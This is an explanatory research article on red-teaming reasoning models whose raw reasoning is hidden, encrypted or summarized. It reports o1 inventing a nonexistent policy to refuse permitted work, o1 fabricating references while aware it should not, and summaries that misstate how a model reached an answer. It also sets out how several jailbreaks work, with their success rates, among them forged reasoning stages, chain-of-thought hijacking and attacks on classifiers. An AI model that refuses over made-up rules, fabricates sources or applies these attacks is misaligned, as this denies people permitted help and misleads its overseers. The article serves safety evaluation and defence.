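# Red-teaming reasoning models when their reasoning is hidden or summarized

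## What reasoning models write, and what outsiders are shown

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before answering. The full, unedited text of that reasoning is called the raw reasoning, chain of thought or reasoning trace. Reasoning models went on sale in late 2024, and people now use them for mathematics, programming and long tasks that involve other software. The leading commercial developers withhold the raw reasoning. Customers receive the answer and may also receive a reasoning summary, a shorter text that a model writes to show in place of the raw reasoning. Most outside researchers who test these systems for safety have the same access as other customers.

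### From question to answer

A reasoning model uses the extra text as working space. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text so far. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, a model without this space gets one attempt at an answer and cannot check it or change course. A reasoning model can restate the problem, try an approach, check the result and abandon the approach if it fails. The text may run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands.

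OpenAI's (2024) system card (a published safety report) for its o1 model includes parts of an exchange in which a user asked for a study plan for an application to a Chinese university. The model reasoned that study plans are part of the admissions process and that universities warn against using AI to cheat. It concluded that writing the plan would count as cheating, so it should not produce it. OpenAI had no rule against writing such plans. The user saw only a one-line apology and refusal.

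Someone who reads only that refusal might attribute it to a real company policy or to the user's rather garbled request. OpenAI could learn more because it had a reasoning monitor, a model or person that reads raw reasoning to flag misbehavior. Here the monitor was another model, GPT-4o, instructed to look for deception. It reviewed about 102,000 pieces of o1's reasoning on artificial prompts and flagged 180. In 91 of those, o1 had made up a policy and withheld something because of it.

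Raw reasoning is still only evidence about what a model did. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how closely written reasoning reflects what produced the answer, and it varies. When Anthropic first showed its Claude models' reasoning, it warned that models very often base decisions on factors that don't appear in the text, and that monitoring the text could not support strong claims about safety.

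Red-teaming means attacking a system to find failures before others exploit them. With language models, much of the work concerns jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A red-teamer chooses something the model should refuse, tries to get it anyway, and adjusts the next attempt based on the response. For o1, OpenAI assembled four sets of jailbreaks, drawn from real ChatGPT traffic, publicly known jailbreaks, human red-teamers, and an academic benchmark called StrongReject. It also ran a campaign with external red-teamers, and the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes ran their own tests before release. All of this testing depends on reading the model's responses. Two failed attempts can end in the same one-line refusal, one because the model recognized the attack and the other because it misread the question, and a tester would want to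 follow them up differently.

### One request, step by step

Testers mostly reach commercial models through an API (application programming interface), which lets programs send requests to the model. In an example from Google Cloud's *Thought signatures*, a user asks an assistant to check the status of a flight and, if the flight is late, to book a taxi for two hours before departure.

The user's software sends this request to Google with a list of tools the model may call, one for flight status and one for taxis. On Google's servers, the model writes raw reasoning that leads to a flight lookup. It then has to stop, because the lookup happens on the user's side. The response contains the call to the flight tool, a summary of the reasoning if the software asked for one, and an encrypted reasoning block. This block is a long string of characters that encodes the raw reasoning so that only the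 provider can read it.

The user's software runs the lookup, which shows that the flight now leaves at noon. The software then sends back the whole conversation, with the result added and the block unchanged. The provider decrypts the block, and the model resumes with its earlier reasoning and calls the taxi tool for ten o'clock. That call comes with a second block, which the software also sends back before the user gets a final answer. Google Cloud compares the block to a "save state" in a game. Without the block, the model loses the steps that led to the tool call, and with the Gemini 3 models, a request that omits a required block fails with an error.

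The other two providers work in much the same way. Anthropic puts the block in a field called "signature", and OpenAI puts it in one called "encrypted_content". None of the companies has described the cryptography in detail, so outsiders have had to learn about it by experiment. The cryptographer Matthew Green spent a weekend testing the Anthropic and OpenAI versions and published the results in Cryptography Engineering's *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026). The blocks grew and shrank with the amount of reasoning, and any change to the protected data produced an error when the block was sent back. He concluded that the blocks hold authenticated ciphertext, which an outsider can neither read nor alter undetected. He also found that Anthropic's "signature" did not appear to contain a cryptographic signature.

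*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons for sending customers the reasoning in encrypted form. The first is confidentiality. Encryption hides the reasoning from competitors, who might otherwise use it for distillation (training one model on the outputs or reasoning of another to copy its abilities), and it limits the exposure of sensitive or harmful passages. The second is integrity. If customers could edit the reasoning, they could write compliant thoughts into it and so steer the model past its safeguards. The third is that the provider does not have to store anything between requests, which some customers insist on for their own data. In May 2025, OpenAI's *New tools and features in the Responses API* announced encrypted reasoning items, which let customers with a zero-retention agreement carry reasoning from one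 request to the next without leaving it on OpenAI's servers.

A provider needs the encrypted block when it wants the customer to keep the reasoning text without being able to read it. If the text didn't have to be secret, the provider could return it unencrypted. A provider can also keep the text secret by not sending it out at all. OpenAI and Google both let customers leave the conversation on the company's servers, in which case the customer's software has no block to handle.

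Despite the protection, Panfilov and colleagues, among others, got readable reasoning out of the blocks in 2026. The newest models have tighter checks. Blocks from Claude Fable 5.2 work only in the account that produced them or in one linked to it. From GPT-6.2 on, OpenAI removes a block if the customer has edited the conversation before it, and Anthropic may reject a request with such an edit.

These checks can interfere with testing, a problem neither company discusses in its guide. A tester might replay a conversation with one earlier message changed, to see whether that message caused a later bad action. On the newest models, the change can cause the model's earlier reasoning to be removed or the request to fail. If the reasoning is removed, the two runs differ by more than the changed message, and the tester may not notice unless the software checks the response for removed items.

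### What developers have displayed since 2024

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from the start. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1 on September 12, 2024, as a model that had learned to use its chain of thought through large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, published the same day, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) reported that API users paid for reasoning tokens they could not see. ChatGPT users saw a readable account of the steps, which a separate mechanism had produced from the original reasoning. OpenAI said it had considered user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning. Willison objected that he could run a complex prompt without being able to see how the model had dealt with it.

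For a few months, hiding the reasoning looked like one company's choice. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with its reasoning shown in full. Anthropic did the same in February with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although it said it was concerned that the visible text might help people build better jailbreaks. In May, it switched to summaries with the Claude 4 models. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, written for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud, describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet as returning its full reasoning and the Claude 4 models as returning a summary along with the full text in encrypted form.

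The change was smaller at first than that contrast implies. When Anthropic launched Claude 4, it said that only about 5% of thought processes were long enough to need summarizing, and that users would see the rest in full. Summaries later became the norm, and then they began to disappear too. Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* records that by the time of Claude Mythos Preview, in spring 2026, the default was to return no reasoning text. Panfilov and colleagues found that by July 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all stopped returning plain-text reasoning through their APIs.

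The companies' current documentation confirms this, though the details differ in ways that matter to a tester. According to Anthropic's guide, its newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, return an empty reasoning field by default. A customer can request a summary, which a different model writes, but no display setting returns the raw text. Some current Claude models may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning as part of the answer. When Claude works with tools, it can write short progress updates for the person watching. With summaries switched on, these updates arrive in the same format as the reasoning summaries, and Anthropic states that a reader cannot tell the two apart. A tester reading the log may therefore mistake a note to the user for a summary of private reasoning.

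An ordinary user can discover this by accident. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the session logs of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to read the model's reasoning, and finding a 600-character signature but no reasoning text. McCanna also reports that, according to the documentation at the time, the full output required an enterprise agreement. If so, some paying customers could get the raw text by contract, but not through a setting in the public API.

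OpenAI's documentation, which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, also states plainly that raw reasoning stays inside the company. Customers receive summaries only if their software requests them, and for the latest models they may first have to verify their organization. Every response includes the exact number of reasoning tokens, so a tester can see that one question took far more reasoning than another. OpenAI's sample summary, about the capital of France, is written in the first person and dwells on whether to add a hint of the city's charm. The answer that follows is only six words long. Readers could easily mistake a summary like this for the model's own reasoning.

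Google's *Gemini thinking* lists Gemini 3.8 Flash as the newest model and does not mention Gemini 4. Google always returns the encrypted block with the final answer, but includes summaries only on request. It recommends that developers study the summaries to understand failures, which is useful to the extent that a summary keeps what caused the failure. All three companies charge for the full reasoning, regardless of how much they display.

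Open-weight models are the exception. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model and read everything it writes. Some of these models come from companies that hide the reasoning of their other models. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a programmer asked why the company's specification included a field for full reasoning text. The field turned out to be for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

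Researchers rely on such models for this reason. In *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret*, Lu, Tsai and colleagues (2026) compared what two open-weight Qwen models reasoned internally with what the models could be induced to show a user. They could record the internal text of these models, and they left out commercial models because the providers' terms restrict such extraction. Researchers can even write part of an open-weight model's reasoning themselves. Panfilov and colleagues gave Kimi K3, a Chinese model, the first line of reasoning on a physics problem and published its continuation. Findings about Qwen or Kimi may carry over to Claude or GPT, but someone without access to the reasoning of Claude or GPT has few ways to check.

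### Four levels of access

How much an external tester can learn about a model's reasoning depends first on which of four levels of access they have. Each level in the table includes everything in the level above it.

| Level | What the tester can read | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Answers only | Answers, tool calls and other actions, often with a count of reasoning tokens | API users on default settings |
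| 2. Answers with summaries | Reasoning summaries as well | API users who switch summaries on; ChatGPT users; many academic and contracted red-teamers |
| 3. Raw reasoning | The full text | Some contracted evaluators and government institutes, by agreement; anyone, for an open-weight model |
| 4. Raw reasoning with facts about training and internal use | Also how the developer trained the model, and how it uses and monitors the model in-house | A few evaluators with specially negotiated access |

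Output-only access covers the first two levels, since a summary is also an output. Moving from the first level to the second is easy and often takes only a change to one setting. Moving from the second to the third requires the developer's consent, unless the model is open-weight or the tester is willing to break through the protection.

The fourth level is included because a tester cannot tell from a transcript how training shaped it. If a tester read a thousand pieces of raw reasoning and found no sign of an intention to deceive, that would be reassuring if the developer had left the reasoning alone in training. It would be much less reassuring if training had penalized suspicious-looking thoughts, because the model might have learned to leave them out of the text while acting as before. OpenAI acknowledged this problem when it launched o1, writing in a passage Willison quotes that monitoring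 works only if the model is free to express its thoughts unaltered, and that it therefore could not train the chain of thought to comply with policy or to please users. A tester has to learn from the developer whether its training runs followed that rule.

How a developer uses a model internally also matters. Its staff may run the model with more permissions than any customer has, or before the public version exists, so a tester may learn little from the public version's reasoning about how the model behaves in internal use.

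The levels describe only access to reasoning, so testers at any level may have any combination of other privileges. A government institute that gets a model weeks before release may still see only summaries of its reasoning. So may a contractor that gets a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply with any request so that testers can measure its underlying abilities.

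## How much a reasoning summary leaves out

Most outside testers can see only a summary of a model's reasoning. OpenAI, for example, has trained the model that writes its summaries to leave some things out. A summary can still help a tester who knows what summaries tend to omit.

### How a summary is made

The summarizing model, or summarizer, works from the raw reasoning. At Anthropic, the reasoning model is not given the summary, so the summary cannot influence the answer. The summary reaches the customer in pieces and with little delay, which suggests that the summarizer writes the opening before the reasoning has finished. If so, it writes the opening without information about which early ideas the reasoning model will later abandon. Anthropic says in its guide that summaries preserve the key ideas, but gives no measurement of how well they do so.

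OpenAI has described more of what its summarizer removes. In February 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1 with visible reasoning, OpenAI changed what ChatGPT showed for its o3-mini model. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1*, the company said it hid the raw reasoning because it was hard to understand. It said an extra processing step removed unsafe content and simplified complex ideas. That step could also translate the result for people who use ChatGPT in other languages, so a tester working in Portuguese might be reading text that had been both simplified and translated.

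OpenAI has also tested its summaries, though only for certain faults. It had trained the summarizer for o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, not to produce disallowed content, and it reused that summarizer when it launched o1. When OpenAI gave o1-preview a standard set of requests for testing refusals, 0.06% of completions had disallowed content in the summary but not in the answer. OpenAI also tried to make the model reproduce its training data and found no improper copying in the summaries. A few months later, in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) reported that the summarizer for those models scored 0.95 for safe output on the standard refusal test, meaning that about one summary in twenty broke the content policy. The two figures are not comparable, because the 0.06% leaves out cases where the answer was also unsafe.

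None of these tests measures accuracy. A summarizer that wrote "I considered the request" every time would pass them all.

Sometimes the user gets no summary, even after asking for one. Google may return an empty summary if the model did too little reasoning or if the reasoning involved images with no text equivalent. When o1 came out, OpenAI did not produce summaries for questions that included an image. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a programmer showed an o3 response with a tool call and an empty summary, although the request had asked for a detailed one. Later posts in the thread reported an empty summary from GPT-5 and a single o3 response with 12 empty summaries.

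Anthropic's API may also return a block marked as redacted, with no readable text, when the company withholds part of the reasoning for safety reasons. The tester then at least knows something is missing. An ordinary summary has no mark where the summarizer dropped a passage.

### Omission, tidying and substitution

A summary can mislead in three ways. It can omit a thought that appears in the raw reasoning, turn confused or illegible text into orderly prose, or describe a route to the answer that the model did not take.

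Any summary leaves something out, but the removal of unsafe content causes red-teamers more trouble. If a model works through a forbidden request in detail and then refuses, they want to know how far it got, but the summarizer is designed to remove that part.

Leaving out a single sentence can also change what a tester concludes. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked o1 for papers on X-ray alignment. The raw reasoning included a reminder not to invent references and the option of admitting that it had none. The model then supplied four, and OpenAI searched for the first but could not find it. A summary could accurately report that the model had looked for papers, yet omit the only evidence that it knew not to invent them. OpenAI's reasoning monitor flagged 43 cases in which o1 had made something up and its reasoning showed signs that it knew.

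A summary that tidies up a model's reasoning can hide how confident the model was and how well its reasoning held together. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that a provider's summary may drop hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and may add unsupported claims or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They did not test this, because their experiments used open-weight models whose raw reasoning they could read.

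Panfilov and colleagues asked GPT-5 to think privately about an obscure chemistry topic and to answer with the single word "Ready". The piece of reasoning they recovered begins "We need need comply" and continues in clipped notes, with missing words and unanswered questions. They found this sort of writing more often in GPT models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, than in Claude or Gemini. They did not print a summary beside it, so the example shows only the kind of text that a summarizer may have to tidy.

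A weaker model had copied out the GPT-5 text and might have garbled it. But raw reasoning that OpenAI published in the o1 system card is garbled too, with sentences such as "We can’t textual references" and "There’s no disclaim synergy with real references." A tester who saw only fluent summaries would not know that the model sometimes reasoned like this. That matters to anyone relying on a reasoning monitor, because the monitor has to interpret the original text.

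### A remembered answer that looked like a derivation

The clearest published case of substitution involves Claude Opus 4.8. Panfilov and colleagues gave it a problem from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. The task is to find the smallest possible total distance from a point to the five corners of a pentagon *ABCDE*, given its side lengths and angles of 60° at *B* and *E*. That minimum has the form *m* + *n*√*p*, and the answer is *m* + *n* + *p*.

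In the summary from Anthropic's API, the model works the problem out. It applies the law of cosines to the triangle with sides 14 and 7, which gives *AC*² = 14² + 7² − 2·14·7·cos 60° = 147, so *AC* = 7√3. It finds *AD* = 13√3 the same way. It then notes that both triangles have a right angle, calls this structure the key to the problem and begins to set up coordinates.

The decoded reasoning begins "This is a known AIME problem. Answer 60." That answer is correct, but the model writes it before calculating *AC* and *AD*. After those calculations, it tries again to recall the solution. It produces the number 38, attributes the problem to the 2019 contest and writes that it should compute the answer properly.

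The calculations in the summary came from the model's reasoning, since the same two lengths appear in the decoded text. But the summarizer left out the opening, where the model already has an answer and is looking for a way to reach it. Without that opening, the calculations look like the way the model found the answer. Even the raw text may not settle the question of faithfulness, which is whether the remembered number or the later work determined the final answer. Still, the summary would mislead a tester who wanted to know whether Opus 4.8 could solve unfamiliar problems of this difficulty. The same could happen in a test of dangerous abilities if the questions and answers were in the training data.

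The missing line might have been visible on an older model. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude Opus 4.6 and its predecessors show the first few lines of their reasoning in more detail, and the remembered answer was in the first few words of the reasoning.

This evidence is seriously limited because Panfilov and colleagues had no original text to compare with their decoded version. They had induced a weaker Claude model to write out the contents of the encrypted block, and that model could have made mistakes. Their main check was to compare the number of tokens in the decoded reasoning with the number of reasoning tokens the provider reported for 120 programming problems. The two were close in most cases, so it is unlikely that the decoder was writing a loose paraphrase, which would usually be much shorter. But similar lengths do not confirm individual words, and the sentence that matters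 in the pentagon problem is only a few tokens long.

How often such cases occur is also unknown. Panfilov and colleagues report a considerable number of unfaithful summaries, but they noticed these incidentally and give no rate. The providers blocked the method after the researchers reported it, so others cannot use it to check newer models. The providers could measure the rate themselves, because they have both the raw reasoning and the summaries.

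### Whether readers do better with the full text

Testers would benefit most from a study in which the same readers look for the same misbehavior in raw reasoning and in summaries of it, but nobody appears to have published one. The closest study, by Algaba and colleagues (2026), measured how well readers can predict whether a model's answer is correct. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) report in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* that its main result was that the benefit of seeing a summary or the full reasoning varied a great deal with the reader's ability and with whether the reader could also see the prompt. They add that readers in such a study may do well just by noticing which questions are hard. Noticing hard questions would not help a reader spot a model that was hiding something.

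A summary might even help some readers. In a user study in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people looking for errors in raw reasoning complained that it was too long, repetitive and badly organized. They had particular trouble following it when the model corrected itself or went back to an earlier point. Models may have similar difficulties. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that wordy reasoning makes weaker models worse at overseeing stronger ones. But one participant in the user study looked for mistakes where the model kept repeating itself, and a good summarizer would probably remove that repetition.

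A reader who has the full reasoning can still miss a problem. Li and colleagues asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade security analyses written by open-weight models. The jurors had the code, the raw reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. On DeepSeek-14B's analyses, the jury's grade matched the human grade 42% of the time, while marking every analysis correct would have matched 53% of the time. Across three open-weight models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

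Yeadon and colleagues found that errors in reasoning can be harder to catch when the final answer is correct. They had eight models act as monitors, looking for errors in 237 step-by-step physics solutions. Three leading models, one of which was also a monitor, had written out the solutions on request. The monitors' average balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to catching errors and avoiding false alarms, was 0.637, where guessing would score 0.5. It rose to 0.796 when the monitors also had the correct answer. With that answer, they caught more errors in solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but the researchers found no evidence of improvement on the 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite an error. When the researchers told the monitors that a wrong answer was correct, the share of faulty solutions they flagged fell by 66 percentage points.

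The Opus 4.8 summary would be hard to catch for the same reason. It has a correct answer and a plausible derivation, so a monitor has little reason to flag it. The raw reasoning would give the monitor an obvious clue, but the results from Li and colleagues suggest the monitor might not use it.

### What a tester can infer

A summary is most useful when it contains something unexpected. If it indicates that the model suspected a test or looked for a way around a rule, the tester has a good reason to run the case again with variations and check whether the model's actions are consistent with that. The summary alone is not proof, because summarizers can add claims that were not in the original reasoning.

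Finding no sign of deception in a summary is much weaker evidence than finding one. If a thousand summaries contain no sign of deception, the model may not have considered deceiving anyone, or the summarizer may have cut the relevant passages as unsafe or condensed them into a general phrase. A tester who reports "no sign of deception in the reasoning" therefore claims too much. "No sign of deception in the summaries" would be accurate, and the report should also give how many summaries were empty.

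The number of reasoning tokens roughly indicates how much a summary leaves out. A three-sentence summary may cover most of 200 tokens of reasoning but cannot cover most of 20,000. A tester can't tell from the count what the missing text was about, but it can help them decide which cases to raise with the developer.

Comparing models by their summaries needs particular care because different models support different summary settings. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from the time of GPT-5.5, the company's computer-use model offers concise summaries and o4-mini offers detailed ones. If worrying remarks become rarer in the summaries from one model to the next, the new model may be better behaved, or its summarizer may write less.

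## Which attacks testers can find without seeing the reasoning

Red-teaming a model is a search in which each response guides the next attempt. Testers can do this with output-only access, and one of the most successful published jailbreaks came from a search guided only by refusals and the length of the reasoning. But the search usually takes longer without the text of the reasoning, and testers will miss some failures however long they search.

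A tester who gets a one-line refusal learns only that the attempt failed. The raw reasoning might contain the rule the model applied, the detail it flagged as suspicious, and any reasons for complying that it considered. With that information, the tester could change a single detail if that was the only problem, or write a new story if the model had identified the whole story as a pretext.

### The cost of searching blind

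Seeing which check an attack failed can save a tester many tries. Suppose an attack has three parts, each of which must pass its own check, and one candidate in ten passes each check. A tester who sees only whether the whole attack worked has to get all three parts right at once. The chance of that is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in 1,000, so it takes 1,000 tries on average. A tester who can see which check failed can work on one part at a time and keep whatever passes. Each part then takes ten tries on average, or about 30 in all. With a fourth check, the figures would be 10,000 and 40.

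The example assumes that the checks are independent, that changing one part does not affect the others, and that the same input always gets the same result. It also assumes that the tester picks candidates at random and that the reasoning correctly identifies the failed check. Most of these assumptions fail for real attacks. A change that satisfies one check may fail another, and unfaithful reasoning may identify the wrong check. Skilled testers also don't guess at random, so they need fewer than 1,000 tries even without feedback.

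Answers can also give partial feedback. Suppose the model refuses outright when the first check fails but replies evasively when only a later check fails. The tester can then solve the first part separately in ten tries and the other two together in another 100. The total of about 110 achieves most of the reduction in tries that reading the reasoning would allow.

### How far answers alone can guide a search

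In *Diagnose Before You Refine*, Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker that uses this kind of partial feedback. A separate model judges whether each response refuses, deflects or engages with the request, and how specific and complete it is. Those scores guide the next attempt. With ten queries per harmful request, the attack succeeded 89.8% of the time on average against five small open-weight models. It succeeded 78% of the time against GPT-4.1-mini, 66% against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 19% against Claude Haiku 5.5.

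The best earlier method in the comparison scored between 4 and 11 percentage points lower on those three commercial models. The methods also differ in how they search, so finer feedback may account for only part of the gain. Still, the results show that a tester can learn a lot from how a model fails to comply.

Some safeguards reveal much less to an attacker. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models and their safeguards, attacked classifiers, separate models that screen conversations for harmful requests. The attacker learns only whether the classifier blocked each input. Random search failed even against basic classifiers, but UK AISI's method succeeded by concentrating on inputs close to the classifier's threshold, where a small improvement in the attack could change the result.

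Defeating Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers took about 660,000 queries, which cost about $330. Defeating the classifier that screens inputs to GPT-5 took about 800,000 queries, which cost about $210. In more than 3,700 hours of earlier human red-teaming, one attack on Anthropic's system had fully succeeded.

Pass-or-fail feedback can therefore be enough for someone who can make hundreds of thousands of failed attempts, but most external testers can't. The attack on OpenAI's classifier ran on accounts exempt from bans, and UK AISI expects that repeated flags would get a standard account banned. The method also took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it with UK AISI's help.

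Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring what reasoning adds, in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*. They studied automated red-teaming in which one model diagnoses a failed attack and another proposes the next. The attacked session itself gave the best diagnoses, drawing on its own observations, constraints and available reasoning. Removing the reasoning reduced the success of later attacks by 6% to 17%. That loss is real but far smaller than the thirtyfold difference calculated above. The figure may not carry over to human testers, because the reasoning was read by the model that had just been attacked.

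An experiment in *CoER* (2026) found a similar result for feedback in general. A trained attacker planted hostile instructions in material that an AI agent would read, with at most three insertions per case. It succeeded in 38.75% of cases when it had a full record of its earlier attempts and the agent's responses, and in 29.57%, about three-quarters as often, when it had neither. Withholding only the earlier attempts or only the agent's updated behavior also lowered the success rate. Even without a record, this attacker had already learned a lot in training, whereas the random guesser in the arithmetic starts with no knowledge.

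### Attacks on the reasoning itself

Some jailbreaks target the reasoning stage, and one would most expect testers to need the reasoning to find these. In *H-CoT*, Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote 50 dangerous requests and disguised them as training material for people such as police officers. They noticed two stages in the reasoning that ChatGPT displayed for o1, in which the model first considered whether the request complied with policy and then worked on the answer.

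Adding a forged policy check that approved the request failed because o1 still detected the danger and refused. Adding an imitation of the second stage raised the success rate from 0.8% to 94.6% on o1 and from 1.2% to 97.6% on o1-pro. Kuo and colleagues suggest that the imitation moves the model on to solving the task before it has properly checked the request, though they present their analysis as an analogy and not a proof. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking had much weaker safeguards. The attack raised the rate of harmful answers from 79.2% to 96.8% on DeepSeek-R1 and from 91.6% to 100% on Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking.

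The researchers built the attack from summaries of o1's reasoning, because ChatGPT never displayed the raw text. The summaries evidently kept enough of the original's style and order to imitate. For o3-mini, they used an API that displayed no reasoning and reused the text built from o1's summaries, and the success rate rose from 8.4% to 98.0%. (They describe o3-mini as somewhat less affected than o1, but their average success rates show the opposite.) Hiding o3-mini's reasoning therefore gave it little protection while o1's summaries were on display, although a tester with access only to o3-mini would have had no such text to imitate and might not have found the attack.

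*AutoRAN* (Liang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) automated a similar approach. A weaker model with few safeguards drafts a plausible line of reasoning for the harmful task and builds a request around it. If the target refuses and displays its reasoning, the attacker revises the request to address the concern it shows. If the target refuses without displaying any reasoning, the attacker starts again with a different framing. These two cases differ in much the same way as the two testers in the arithmetic.

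The system succeeded on every request within ten turns, as judged by the attacking model itself. Liang and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning is a critical weakness, but their results support this less than the overall success rate suggests. Nearly all the attacks on OpenAI's o3 worked on the first turn, before the attacker had seen any of o3's reasoning. On o4-mini, 38 of 50 requests from one benchmark and 31 of 50 from another succeeded on the first turn. Seeing the reasoning could have helped only with the other 12 and 19, and reframing the request might have been enough for some of those.

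*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that testers can find without seeing the reasoning text. It places a harmful request after a long, harmless puzzle, so the model may reason for several minutes before reaching the request. An automated attacker refined the puzzles using the length of the target's reasoning and its answers, including whether it refused. Testers can often get both from an ordinary API. OpenAI's, for example, reports the number of reasoning tokens with every response.

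The researchers tried the attack on 100 harmful requests and ran their own versions of the two earlier attacks for comparison. The table gives the share of requests on which each attack succeeded.

| Model | H-CoT | AutoRAN | Chain-of-Thought Hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 69% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 65% | 47% | 94% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 66% | 61% | 100% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 11% | 5% | 94% |

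H-CoT did worse here than in the original study, perhaps because the models had better safeguards. The requests and the implementation also differed, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. The last row of the table shows how testing with a fixed list of known jailbreaks can mislead. A tester who used only the two earlier attacks would have judged Claude 4 Sonnet fairly robust.

Zhao and colleagues found the attack through outputs, but they needed open-weight models to study why it worked. In Qwen3-14B, they identified a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal. Removing it raised the success rate of harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it cut compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%. The pattern weakened as they lengthened the harmless reasoning from about 1,000 tokens to 47,000, an effect they call "refusal dilution". Raw reasoning alone might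 not have revealed this effect, because a reader would see a long puzzle solution followed by compliance.

Reasoning length may not matter in the same way for every model. On GPT-5-mini, the attack succeeded on 72% of 50 requests at minimal reasoning effort, 76% at low and 68% at high. These results differ by two or four requests, and OpenAI does not specify how closely the effort setting controls the length of the reasoning.

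### What testers have found on 2026 models

The published rates for these three attacks come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and later work has mostly tested related ideas. Fake reasoning appeared again in *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes an automated attacker trained by playing against defending models. One attack it learned was to write text that resembled the defender's own chain of thought.

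The same work found that a GPT-5.5 attacker did about as well as human attackers when it couldn't try its attacks on the defender, and that its success rate rose significantly when it could. Testers therefore benefit from being allowed many attempts, however much of the reasoning the provider shows.

An attacker may not need to see a model's reasoning. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) describes 25 ways to plant a false "thought" in a user's message to make an AI agent disclose customer data. Its first study tests four variants of each on three open-weight models, GLM-5.3-Flash and two from the Qwen3.8 family. The planted thoughts are short and deliberately not tailored to any one model. Testers can use the same approach on a commercial model because a disclosure would appear in the output.

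Reasoning can also protect a model. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an attack that uses encoded text. The researchers say the easiest way for a provider to prevent it is to keep reasoning switched on. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first model to return an error when a customer tries to switch reasoning off. The researchers expect that model and later ones to be mostly resistant to the current version of the attack. They had reported the problem to Anthropic but do not know whether their report influenced the change.

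When a provider lets testers turn reasoning on or off, they can run an attack both ways and compare the answers. If the attack works only with reasoning off, the reasoning is probably part of the defense. Testers can no longer run this simple test on Claude Fable 5 because of the same change that seems to have blocked the attack.

Expert testers can still break the safeguards of recent leading models. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that works across many requests. It produced prohibited cybersecurity content for the malicious queries OpenAI supplied, including in long conversations where the model acted as an agent. The testers used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to build software that applied the pattern throughout a conversation. OpenAI does not say whether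 the testers could read GPT-5.5's reasoning while developing the jailbreak.

### Reading a safety monitor's reasoning

In an earlier project, OpenAI did let UK AISI read hidden reasoning to find attacks. The project began in May 2025 and concerned safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) states that the institute could read the chain of thought of OpenAI's internal safety monitors, which are separate from the model that answers the user, "to more efficiently identify vulnerabilities".

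A monitor's reasoning is useful in a different way from the answering model's. It may identify what gave away a flagged attack, or contain the mistaken interpretation that made a missed attack seem harmless. Without that reasoning, a tester facing a blocked conversation has little more information than UK AISI had in its work on classifiers.

The institute attacked prototype safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The teams met roughly once a week. The work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, including universal jailbreaks against the monitors, which the testers found both by hand and with automated methods. OpenAI responded with product changes, fixes to its policy enforcement, and further training for its classifiers.

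No published comparison shows how much of this depended on the monitors' reasoning. UK AISI also had helpful-only models, details of how the safeguards worked, permission to switch some of them off and protection from account bans. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits the institute's in-depth access as a whole, including non-public tools and safeguard details. Some of the discoveries may have had little to do with reasoning. For example, the testers found configuration errors that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. If a monitor never received that content, it would have written no reasoning about it.

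OpenAI points out that real attackers would not have these advantages and would find some of the same failures much harder to discover. The number of vulnerabilities is therefore a poor estimate of the danger from ordinary users. By the end of the work, finding a universal attack on the full system took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. Someone without special permission would probably have lost their account before finding one. But the access was meant to help testers find weaknesses before attackers did, so an advantage over attackers is desirable.

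### Help for attackers

Anything that speeds up a tester's search can also speed up an attacker's. Kuo and colleagues recommend that developers hide the policy check and any other details in the reasoning that relate to safety rules. They approved of a change in ChatGPT that replaced o3-mini's displayed thinking with "None" for some dangerous requests. Such a change would also hide the part of the reasoning that red-teamers most want to read.

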